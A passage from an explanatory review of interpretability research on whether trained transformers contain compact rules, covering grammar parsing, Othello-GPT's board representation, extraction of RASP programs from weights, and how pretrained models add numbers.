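The last line follows from the rule R → P Q, because DP(0, 2, P) and DP(2, 4, Q) are both true and the two stretches meet at position 2. In general, if the grammar has a rule a → b c, then

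DP(k, i, b) and DP(i, j, c) together give DP(k, j, a)

A transformer that works this way needs to store its results and combine them. The probes showed that the networks keep a phrase's hidden symbol near the phrase's last position. At position 4 in the example, the network would therefore have information about Q but would need to fetch the information about P from position 2, which attention can do.

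To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the model's attention. Attention depends strongly on distance, so they subtracted the average at each distance. In what remained, the ends of phrases attended most strongly to the ends of the phrases just before them. This pattern resembles the step that combines two neighbouring results. Predicting the next symbol requires a similar step. For example, after 1 2, a P may have ended or may still continue, so 1 or 2 can come next but 3 can't.

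Zhao and colleagues had proved that a transformer can run a parser of this kind, but not that training produces one. Allen-Zhu and Li's results are evidence that training produces something similar. The results don't identify the particular algorithm, and Allen-Zhu and Li consider identifying it nearly impossible because the same table of results can be filled in exponentially many ways. The evidence is also correlational, since a probe can read information the network doesn't use, and an attention pattern can match an algorithm the network isn't running.

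The fixed-attention network can't direct its attention to phrase boundaries, yet the probes recovered the hidden symbols from it as accurately as from any other network in the table. On the hardest grammar, the fixed-attention network's predictions diverged from the true probabilities by 0.00112 per symbol, compared with 0.00455 for the standard design and 0.00043 for the relative-position network. Attention to boundaries may explain why the relative-position network does best, but most of the networks' performance doesn't depend on it.

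### Recursion

Every string in these languages comes from exactly six rounds of rewriting, and no symbol appears at more than one level. A phrase therefore never contains another phrase of its own type, and a network could learn separate rules for each level. This means the experiments don't test recursion.

Networks do worse when a grammar allows recursion. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) tested small models trained on recursive grammars and found that they struggled more with deep nesting than with length. It reports the same pattern in GPT-5.1 Instant, which solved all five long chains of shallow arithmetic operations but only two of five expressions nested seven deep, although the chains contained more terms. Such failures may reflect a limit on performance, in Chomsky's sense, rather than a missing rule. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*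 (2026), a theoretical account of how networks learn layered grammars, leaves recursive rules to future work.

### Training data that fit two rules

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the grammar was the only short description of the data. Real text is often consistent with several rules. For example, English speakers turn "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into the question "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" A hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, and a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, both produce this question. The rules differ on "The dog that can swim will bark", where the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

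In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on examples that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. The five tasks included forming questions in English and German, passives and verb agreement. Of the five training objectives they compared, only ordinary language modelling, in which the network predicts every token of the text, consistently led to hierarchical generalisation. Training the network to produce only the question from the statement usually didn't.

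Even with language modelling, the networks averaged only about 75 per cent accuracy on English questions over five runs, though some runs reached 100 per cent. They became accurate on sentences like those in training much earlier than on sentences that required the hierarchical rule, a delay similar to grokking.

The researchers then looked for both rules inside one network by switching off attention heads without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, the intact network was right on 30 per cent of the sentences for which the two rules give different answers. One selection of heads got all of these sentences right, while another got none right, as the linear rule predicts, but remained perfect on the ordinary test sentences. The method found neither selection in untrained networks, so switching off heads alone had not created the two behaviours.

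Both subnetworks remained through most of training, even as the full network came to follow the hierarchical rule more often. In modular addition, by contrast, training removed the memorised answers once the rule had formed. Ambiguity in the data appears to preserve the linear subnetwork. When the team added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork, even after trying 128 search settings.

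Networks with a single head per layer got about 70 per cent of the disputed sentences right on average. The search generally found neither subnetwork in them, so their answers may come from a mechanism that matches neither rule.

### A score for simplicity and fit

Networks come to follow the hierarchical rule over the linear one, which is surprising because the linear rule looks simpler. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the relevant comparison is between complete descriptions of the training text. They tested this on verb agreement, where the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("The zebra by the yaks swims") and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("The zebra by the yaks swim").

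For each rule, they wrote a grammar that generates whole sentences as sequences of categories, such as determiner, singular noun and verb. The hierarchical version was a context-free grammar. The linear version was a regular grammar, which adds one word at a time from left to right. They scored each grammar G on the training data D using Bayes' rule:

log P(G | D) = log P(G) + log P(D | G) + constant

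The prior P(G) is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The likelihood P(D | G) is higher for grammars that assign more probability to the sentence types in the data. The two parts of description length, |H| and |D:H|, correspond to −log P(G) and −log P(D | G), respectively.

They added two extremes for comparison. The "flat" grammar lists every sentence type separately, so it is a lookup table. The "one-state" grammar lets any category follow any other. Scores nearer zero are better:

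| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Simplicity, 12 types | Fit, 12 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Flat | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar has the best total. It needs 38 rules, compared with 63 for the regular grammar, because it can define a noun phrase once and reuse it, while the regular grammar must repeat the sequence wherever it occurs. The flat grammar fits the data best, but its size greatly worsens its total. With 12 types, the context-free grammar saves little, and the one-state grammar has the best total.

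Transformers trained on the dataset with 120 types chose the hierarchically correct form of the main verb nearly 100 per cent of the time. Those trained on the dataset with 12 types chose it about half the time and showed no preference for either rule, whether they had two layers or twelve. Both datasets contained 50,000 sentences, so the difference came from the variety of structures rather than the amount of text.

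The 120-type result could have come from a cruder heuristic, making verbs agree with the first noun in the sentence. To check, the researchers measured how often the transformers got every verb in a sentence right, including verbs inside relative clauses. The transformers scored substantially higher than the 33 per cent that heuristic would achieve.

The score correctly predicts the outcome in both cases, and changing how strongly the prior favours small grammars didn't reverse the comparisons. But the test covers only two datasets, and the researchers wrote the grammars themselves. Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation at Marr's level of computational theory, not that the networks contain the grammar.

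Hierarchical structure also reduces the amount of data needed, which may help explain why training finds it. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, studied randomly generated layered grammars. Suppose a string has eight symbols that group into pairs, the pairs into fours, and the fours into the whole, and that each symbol, visible or hidden, has ten possible values. An n-gram table that predicts the last symbol from the other seven may need up to 10⁷ contexts. A learner that has identified the hidden symbols needs at most 1,000, because it can predict the last symbol from three others: the neighbouring symbol, the hidden symbol for the neighbouring pair, and the hidden symbol for the other half of the string.

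In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory and experiments, networks learned the hierarchy one level at a time from correlations between symbols. As training data increased, convolutional networks, whose connections match the grouping of neighbouring symbols, improved faster than transformers. The researchers also note that when a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical grammar both fit the training data, transformers don't consistently learn the hierarchical one.

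### Memorising strings while learning a language

A network can learn a language's structure and memorise some of its strings as well. Correct recall of a training string doesn't distinguish the two, because a network that has learned the language may predict the string without having seen it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. In principle, it works as follows:

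1. Train a model on a dataset that omits a particular string, and record the lowest loss the model ever reaches on that string.
2. Train it again with the string included.
3. Count the string as memorised once its loss falls below the earlier minimum.

If the lowest loss on a string is 0.6 without training on it and the loss falls to 0.4 with training on it, the memorisation score is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 0.33. Retraining for every string would take a lot of compute, so in most experiments the team estimated that lowest loss from unseen strings of similar frequency.

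They applied the measure to 18 language models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, which they trained repeatedly on strings from ten artificial languages. A simpler measure, which counts a string as memorised when its loss falls below 0.2, flagged a frequent string at epoch 6, a less frequent one at epoch 10 and a rare one at epoch 12. The new measure flagged them in the opposite order. Frequent strings share most of their grammar rules with other strings, so a model can predict them well without storing them, while rare strings benefit less from training on other strings.

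The models always memorised some strings before they reached their best performance on unseen ones. Training less often on strings that a model had already learned reduced memorisation and often improved performance on new strings. The models therefore memorised strings while they were still learning the language, and memorised different strings at different times. The measure does not show whether a model stores what it has learned about the language as a grammar or as a large set of partial patterns.

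The structure of the training data also affects which mechanisms form. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, compared transformers trained on text from n-gram tables with transformers trained on text from hierarchical grammars. Only those trained on grammars developed induction heads, as the natural-language model OLMo-1B does. The grammar-trained transformers also developed backup mechanisms, in which other components compensate when an experimenter removes one. Data with hidden structure can produce both a compact copying circuit and several components that do overlapping work.

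### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can use the board game Othello to study how a network keeps track of a changing situation. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Here, letters label the rows from top to bottom and numbers label the columns, so B4 is directly below A4.

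Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of moves such as A4, each encoded as an arbitrary token, and was not given the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

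To test for memorisation, the team trained another copy of the network without any games that opened with C5, one of four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, so it wasn't retrieving whole games. Since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, some of the test positions may still have appeared in training.

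Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of the disc on each square. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent. Because the extra layer can do some computation itself, this left open how much of the board the network had already computed.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This lets the network use the same weights to predict moves for both players. The earlier linear probes had been trained to classify discs by colour, and linear probes trained on the "mine" and "yours" labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

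Both teams also changed the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the residual stream to switch one square from "yours" to "mine", for example, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the vector reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had earlier made such changes by a more complicated method, which worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. These experiments show that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

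That representation is compact, because a board of 64 squares with three possible states each takes about 101 bits to describe, however many games lead to it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, also found similar representations in seven language models they trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

### How Othello-GPT computes the board

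A short program can work out the board by replaying the game. After each move, it looks in all eight directions and changes the colour of any trapped discs. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this in one forward pass, because the effect of each move depends on the board left by the one before. A game has up to 60 moves, and the network has eight layers. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a version with a single layer, which has even fewer sequential steps for replaying a game.

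Finding which squares are occupied only requires knowing which moves have been played, because discs never leave the board. Attention heads in the first layer pass on this information, and after that step probes can classify squares as empty or occupied with 98.9 per cent accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is much harder, because a disc can change colour many times.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a rule for ownership that Lin and colleagues had found in a single MLP neuron in 2024. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The table shows two positions in which Black has just played A4 and White is about to move, so "yours" means black:

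| Square | Position 1, before | Position 1, after | Position 2, before | Position 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | Empty | Black | Empty | Black |
| B4 | White | Black | White | White |
| C4 | White | Black | White | White |
| D4 | Black | Black | White | White |
| E4 | White | White | White | White |
| F4 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

In position 1, the new disc and the black disc on D4 trap B4 and C4, so the neuron's output is correct for all three squares. In position 2, the column has no black disc to close the line. Black's move was legal because it trapped a disc in another direction, for example on A5. The neuron still fires because B4 and C4 are occupied, but its output is wrong for all three squares, and other parts of the network have to override it.

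The neuron's rule is one of a collection of heuristics and applies only to particular squares. A general procedure would treat the fifth column the same way as the fourth, but this neuron contributes nothing in the fifth, so other neurons must do the equivalent computation there.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation from up to four yes-or-no tests, such as whether a given square is empty. In layer 5, where the network mainly turns the board into legal moves, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network's predictions remained accurate when they replaced well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, but accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the same neurons with their average activations.

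They also tested individual rules by switching off the neurons that respond to one particular line of discs. For squares outside the central block of 16, this cut a move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of positions where that line made the move legal, compared with 8 per cent of positions where a different line did. The effect is specific to the line, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so other components must support it too.

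More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a small tree. Some may respond to longer combinations of squares, and others may take part in more general computations. Singh and colleagues cite later work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't consist of local rules. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often finishes computing the legal moves in an earlier layer than it finishes computing the full board. They suggest that it uses shortcuts when few empty squares remain, although changing the board still changes its predictions at that stage.

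A set of local rules is feasible because Othello's board is small. Counting every direction and length, 960 lines of discs in total can make a move legal on the 60 playable squares, and Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters. A 16 × 16 board would have 10,576 such lines, 11 times as many, while a program that searches in eight directions would need only a new board size. Judged by how its description grows with the board, the part of Othello-GPT that consists of rules for particular squares is closer to a table than to an algorithm, even though the board it represents is compact.

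A network can therefore hold a compact representation and compute it with a bag of heuristics. Altering the network's representation of the board tests how later layers use it, but not how earlier layers computed it. The work on grammars leaves the same question open. Probes can recover the hidden symbols of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars from the activations, but the network could have computed them with either a general parser or a large collection of rules for particular sequences.

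## Extracting programs from trained weights

To find out how a network computes its answers, researchers can try to translate the whole network into a program that people can read. If the program is short and behaves like the network, that is evidence that the weights contain a compact rule.

A program is stronger evidence of a compact rule than a circuit is, because it applies to inputs of every length. Researchers usually find a circuit using prompts of one form, and its connections run between fixed positions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that copies strings without repeated symbols. The information the network needs for the next symbol could be anywhere in the string, so the circuit has connections from every position, and a longer string needs a larger circuit. A program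 describes all these connections with one instruction, the same match-and-copy rule that induction heads follow.

### Automata and formulas from recurrent networks

Early extraction methods were applied to recurrent networks. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) turned networks that accept or reject strings into finite automata. They used an existing algorithm, L*, which learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether the network accepts a particular string, which they could answer by running the network on it. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. They couldn't check this directly, so they compared the automaton with a simplified version of the network that has finitely many states.

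An automaton handles strings of any length, but its table of states can be long. Tracking brackets nested up to 1,000 deep takes about 1,000 states, whereas a program needs only a counter. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS, a method that extracts formulas rather than automata. According to *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), MIPS converts a recurrent network's internal states into whole numbers, then uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit a dataset. For a network that adds up its inputs, the result can be "new total = old total + input" instead of a table with a row for each total.

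### RASP and longer inputs

Transformers process all positions in parallel, so they need a different kind of program. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced one in 2021 with RASP, which Kwon and Rager (2024), in *RASP*, describe as a programming language designed to mimic transformers. Its main operations correspond to the parts of a layer:

- "Select" compares positions and chooses which ones to read from, as a head's queries and keys do.
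- "Aggregate" combines the values at the chosen positions, as a head does when it sums them.
- An element-wise operation applies the same function at every position, as an MLP does.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, to predict when transformers succeed on inputs longer than those in training. RASP-L has no loops or branches, according to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024). The 2023 paper conjectured that transformers tend to succeed on longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task. Consistent with this, they generalised when counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol or copying strings without repeats. They had difficulty with addition, parity and copying strings with repeats, for which nobody knew of a RASP-L program.

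The conjecture also helped researchers improve transformers' performance on longer inputs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* used it to obtain strong length generalisation on parity and addition. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* considered tasks that a RASP-L program can solve by running repeatedly. It found that transformers that reused their layers, repeating them more times for harder problems, did better on longer inputs than the alternatives it tested.

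This evidence connects the existence of a short program with a network's behaviour, but the network might not be using that program. A tool called Tracr could already compile RASP programs into transformer weights, but testing the conjecture directly required a way to extract programs from trained weights.

### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues' method begins by rewriting the entire network in D-RASP, their own version of the language. The program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. The residual stream sums all contributions, but the program keeps them separate by giving each path through the network its own variable.

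Suppose position i has the symbol vector tᵢ and the position vector pᵢ, and the matrix M combines a head's query and key weights. In the first layer, the head's score for reading from position j is

(tᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀM(tⱼ + pⱼ) = tᵢᵀMtⱼ + tᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMtⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ

Each term on the right becomes a separate "select" line. The term with two symbols might favour positions holding the same symbol as the current position, and the term with two positions might favour the position just before the current one.

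The rewriting depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, which rescales vectors between parts of the network by dividing each one by a measure of its spread. That measure depends on all the contributions to the vector at once. Huang and colleagues replace it with a learned constant. They prove that if the replacement changes nothing, the program computes exactly the same function as the network.

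With four heads per layer, the full program has 56 lines for a one-layer network and 16,201,616 for a four-layer network. These counts assume that the MLPs are split so that each part takes one variable as input. Each layer then multiplies the number of variables by ten, so four layers take it from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the fourth layer alone has 4 × 2,000² = 16 million such lines.

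### Pruning and simplifying the program

The next step removes lines that the network's behaviour doesn't depend on. Huang and colleagues train a gate for each connection, which either passes its value on or, when closed, replaces it with a constant. The constant is the same for every input and position, so a closed gate passes on no information about the input. Training penalises both open gates and differences between the pruned network's predictions and the original's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the researchers first prune connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines, and expand only what is left.

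They then try to replace the remaining learned operations with simple ones from a library. The library includes "same symbol" and "one position back" for "select" lines, and an operation that keeps only the largest entry of a vector for MLPs. When nothing in the library fits, they push a matrix's entries towards zero and whole numbers, or inspect an MLP's outputs on sample inputs.

The researchers judge each program by whether it matches the network's predictions, even when those predictions are wrong. On the algorithmic tasks, a program matches the network on an input only if both make the same top prediction at every position that counted in training. This is a demanding measure of faithfulness, because one different symbol in a long answer makes the whole input a mismatch. Extraction succeeds if some program matches on at least 90 per cent of inputs, and the researchers select the shortest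 such program.

The most readable programs sometimes fall short of this standard. In two published programs, replacing learned operations with simple ones reduced the match to 80 and 86 per cent of inputs. Readable programs from other networks trained on the same two tasks matched on 97 and 92 per cent.

### Which networks yielded programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150. They counted a network as generalising if it got at least 90 per cent of inputs between lengths 101 and 150 right. For each task, they kept the network that generalised best:

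| Type of task | Generalised | Of these, yielded a program | Did not generalise | Of these, yielded a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The network did not generalise on three of the algorithmic tasks, parity, addition and copying strings with repeated symbols, as the conjecture predicts. In the formal-language tasks, the network had to list every symbol that could come next at each point in a valid string.

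Two networks trained to copy strings without repeats provide a more controlled comparison. Both were perfect on strings up to length 50. The smaller network, with two layers and one head per layer, also got 99 per cent of the longest strings right, and the method extracted a program from it. The larger network, with four layers and four heads per layer, got none of the longest strings right, and the method extracted no program from it. A short program solves the task, and the larger network could represent it, but training didn't find it.

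The correspondence between generalising and yielding a program has exceptions. The team trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random seed. Of the 80 networks, 56 generalised and 56 yielded programs, but at least three generalised without yielding a program, and at least three yielded a program without generalising.

Networks trained with different seeds often gave similar programs. On the task of finding the most frequent character, pruning left seven different sets of connections among the ten networks, but all ten gave the same program. The program describes the operations without specifying which head or layer carries them out, so two different circuits can implement the same rule.

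### Finding the most frequent character

The programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines were both for this task, and both shrank to three lines. Bakalova (2026) explains the result in a blog post with the same title as the paper. In words, the program is:

1. Average the symbols at all positions so far, giving each position equal weight.
2. Use each letter's share as its logit, and ignore the markers that show where the string starts and ends.
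3. Convert the logits into probabilities.

The input "banana" has eight positions, counting the two markers. Line 1 gives "a" a share of 3/8, "n" a share of 2/8, and "b" and each marker a share of 1/8. Line 2 therefore gives "a" the highest logit, and line 3 makes it the prediction.

The same three lines work for strings of 150 letters, and there are about 10²¹² such strings. If two letters' counts differ by one in a string that long, their shares of the string differ by less than 0.007. In much longer strings, the difference might be too small for the network to detect, but that would reflect its limited precision rather than a gap in the rule.

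### Brackets nested four deep

The program for brackets of one type, nested at most four deep, has four lines. It begins with the same equal-weight average, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. An MLP step then turns the shares into a score for each possible next symbol, and the last two lines convert the scores into a yes-or-no answer for each. The MLP's outputs follow these rules:

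- An opening bracket may come next if (share of opening − share of closing) < 4 × (share of the start marker).
- A closing bracket may come next if the share of opening brackets is larger than the share of closing ones.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

Every string has exactly one start marker, so its share provides a unit for measuring depth. The table shows how the rules apply to three strings:

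| Text so far | Start marker | Opening | Closing | Open another? | Close one? | End? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| ( ( ( ( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| ( ) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The program stores no strings, and a limit of five would require only a different number in the first rule. But it ignores the order of the brackets, so for the invalid string ") (" it would compute equal shares and allow the string to end. Training never exposed this weakness because it used only valid strings. With several types of bracket, shares alone wouldn't be enough, since the network would also need to track which type was opened last.

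No operation in the library fitted the MLP step, so Huang and colleagues inferred the three rules from sample inputs and outputs. The networks for depths 2 and 12 used more complicated versions of the method, with unequal weights for opening and closing brackets. The program for depth 12 has 14 lines.

### Tables inside the programs

A short program can still contain a lookup table. Library operations replaced only 34 per cent of the "select" operations in the published programs, 30 per cent of the operations that produce logits, and 19 per cent of the MLP operations. The remaining operations contain learned numbers or functions, so a program's line count understates the length of its full description.

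Some of these tables are small, and they grow with the number of symbols but not with the length of the input. In the counting task, where the network must count from one number to another, such as from 12 to 16, one line of the program contains a matrix that maps each number to the next. As in modular addition, the matrix has an entry for each number. For the language of strings made of some a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's, almost the whole program is a table of which symbols can follow which.

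In another task, training moved the network towards a larger table. The network had to copy strings in which single symbols could repeat but pairs of neighbouring symbols could not. At one point in training, the extracted program compared the current and previous symbols separately and added the two scores. After further training, it used a variable with an entry for every combination of three symbols, or 4,096 entries for the 16 ordinary symbols. Accuracy had hardly changed. Both programs handle longer strings, but the later one grows with the cube of the number of symbols.

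### The Discrete Transformer

Zhang and colleagues made extraction easier by changing the architecture before training. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each layer appends its results instead of adding them to existing ones. Attention heads can only fetch a number from another position, while small MLPs do the arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. Early in training, the network can blend several sources for each number, but this blending gradually decreases until each component reads from a single source.

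Two methods then turn the components into Python. For each head, the researchers test whether it always looks back a fixed distance or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression. One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits was 1. The extracted code, after simplification, was

yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜxₜ₋₁

which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 otherwise.

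The extracted programs reached 100 per cent accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the motion of a damped oscillator, to which MIPS doesn't apply. Their accuracy was 2 per cent on one physics task and 67 per cent on a division task. The benchmark excluded tasks whose rules the symbolic regression tool couldn't readily express, so it doesn't measure how often extraction would succeed in general.

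The architecture also affects which program the network learns. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, it normally computed

xₜ₋₁ + ReLU(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

When the researchers removed the MLPs, attention picked out the larger number directly. Models can learn different rules for the same task, as with the Clock and Pizza methods for modular addition.

These results show that a transformer can learn a program when its design permits little else. They are weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, which can spread a computation over many overlapping directions. The design restrictions also mean that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows. Huang and colleagues' programs come from networks with a standard architecture and standard training, so they are more direct evidence of what ordinary training produces.

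### What a failed extraction means

When extraction fails on a network that doesn't generalise, Huang and colleagues regard the failure as evidence that the network lacks a short program. They accept, however, that extraction can also fail when a network has one. For five formal languages, for example, the networks generalised almost perfectly, but extraction failed because the networks relied on the original layer normalisation.

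The task can't explain some of these failures, since the method succeeded for brackets nested 2, 4 and 12 deep but not 3 deep, and for strings of a's with an even length but not those whose length is a multiple of four. The networks on which it failed might have learned an equally short rule that depends on normalisation, or a messier procedure that happens to work up to length 150. Even when the researchers kept the original normalisation, most of these networks still needed many of their connections, so normalisation was probably not the only obstacle.

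One failure has a theoretical explanation. It involves a language whose valid strings must have a 0 before a final run of 2s, so the network has to recall the last symbol that wasn't a 2. Earlier work had shown that C-RASP, a related version of RASP, can't express this language. The network still got every test string right, possibly because the team didn't design especially hard ones.

Extraction may also fail because a program has to reproduce a network's errors on long inputs as well as its correct answers, and those errors may follow no simple pattern. The team checked six networks that were at least 99.4 per cent accurate up to length 50 but failed on much longer inputs. When programs had to match the networks only up to length 50, extraction worked for three of them. For the other three, the match remained close to zero once the team simplified the normalisation. A network can therefore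 give near-perfect answers within the training range using a mechanism that this method can't reduce to a short program, although a different method might succeed.

The successful extractions have limits too. The match criterion allows the program to differ from the network on up to one input in ten, and the team checked the match only on inputs up to length 150. The networks are small, and each learned a single task. They use learned labels for absolute positions, while most modern language models represent position in other ways. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model amounts to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that it may contain short programs for particular tasks, with induction heads as a possible example.

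The normalisation assumption may be a smaller barrier in language models than it seems. Huang and colleagues cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned pretrained models to work with simplified normalisation and found little loss of performance. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a program extracted afterwards would describe the modified model.

### Programs for parts of pretrained models

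Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tried a more limited form of extraction on pretrained models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 examples of where an attention head looks and asked it to write a Python function that predicts this from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the head's actual attention weights:

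overlap = Σ min(actual, predicted) / Σ max(actual, predicted)

If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one, a program that predicts 1.0 on the first token has an overlap of 0.8/1.2, or 67 per cent. The median overlap for the best-fitting programs was as high as 70 per cent on simple stories.

The team then replaced the heads' attention weights with the programs' predictions, starting with the heads that the programs fitted best. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. Replacing up to 30 or 40 per cent didn't significantly reduce scores on question-answering tests. When the team used programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose more than tenfold after the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads were replaced.

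However, many of the replaced heads do little. They attend mainly to the first token, and in TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. In GPT-2 and Llama, programs did better than deletion at every level the team tested, so some of the programs reproduced attention patterns that the models use.

These programs predict only which tokens an attention head attends to. The original weights still determine what information the head moves and what the MLPs do with it. The programs could also call spaCy and NLTK, software libraries that analyse grammar, so a function of a few lines may rely on a large language-processing system. In that case, the function's length is a poor measure of how compact the head's own mechanism is.

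Language models can also examine weights directly. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level language models, trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Latin letters. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the head that Kundu had measured as copying earlier text, but it also named English as the training language, which suggests that it was guessing from what is common. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognises, such as known attention circuits, but falls back on prior expectations about the training data. This approach might therefore miss an unfamiliar rule. It also describes individual components rather than producing a program for a whole task, such as adding two numbers.

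## How pretrained language models add numbers

Addition is a common test case for whether pretrained models contain rules. The correct rule is short, and models learn to add from general text rather than from a training set built around addition. Three research groups studied how such models add in 2024 and 2025. One described a bag of heuristics, another a trigonometric algorithm, and the third a small lookup table combined with a rough estimate. Two of the groups examined some of the same models, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement.

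In the experiments, the model reads a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and has to give "158" as the next token in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. In most of these models, every number up to a limit such as 999 is one token, so the model doesn't receive the digits separately.

### Neurons that respond to 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They located the relevant circuit by replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measuring how far probability moved from the original answer, 158, towards 38. In Llama3-8B, the model they describe in most detail, only a few attention heads made much difference. Each copies information about one number or the operator to the final position,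 where MLP layers in the second half of the network raise the logit of the right answer. On problems that the full model answers correctly, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four basic operations.

For each operation, the 200 most influential neurons in each of these layers (about 1.5 per cent), or 3,200 neurons in total, were enough for high faithfulness. Plots of each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem show that many neurons respond to simple patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of a single operand, such as whether the first number is even, and often supply information to later layers instead of directly raising the logits of answers.

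The table shows how such rules can single out 158. The range rule belongs to the neuron in layer 24. The other three are of kinds that the team found, with details invented for illustration:

| Rule for the result | 157 | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | + | + | + | |
| Even | | + | + | + |
| Last digit is 8 | | + | + | + |
| Tens digit is 5 | + | + | | + |
| Votes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

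None of these rules stores the answer to a particular problem. For example, a neuron that fired for every result from 150 to 180 would cover 25,916 of the 501,501 subtractions that use whole numbers up to 1,000 and don't give a negative result.

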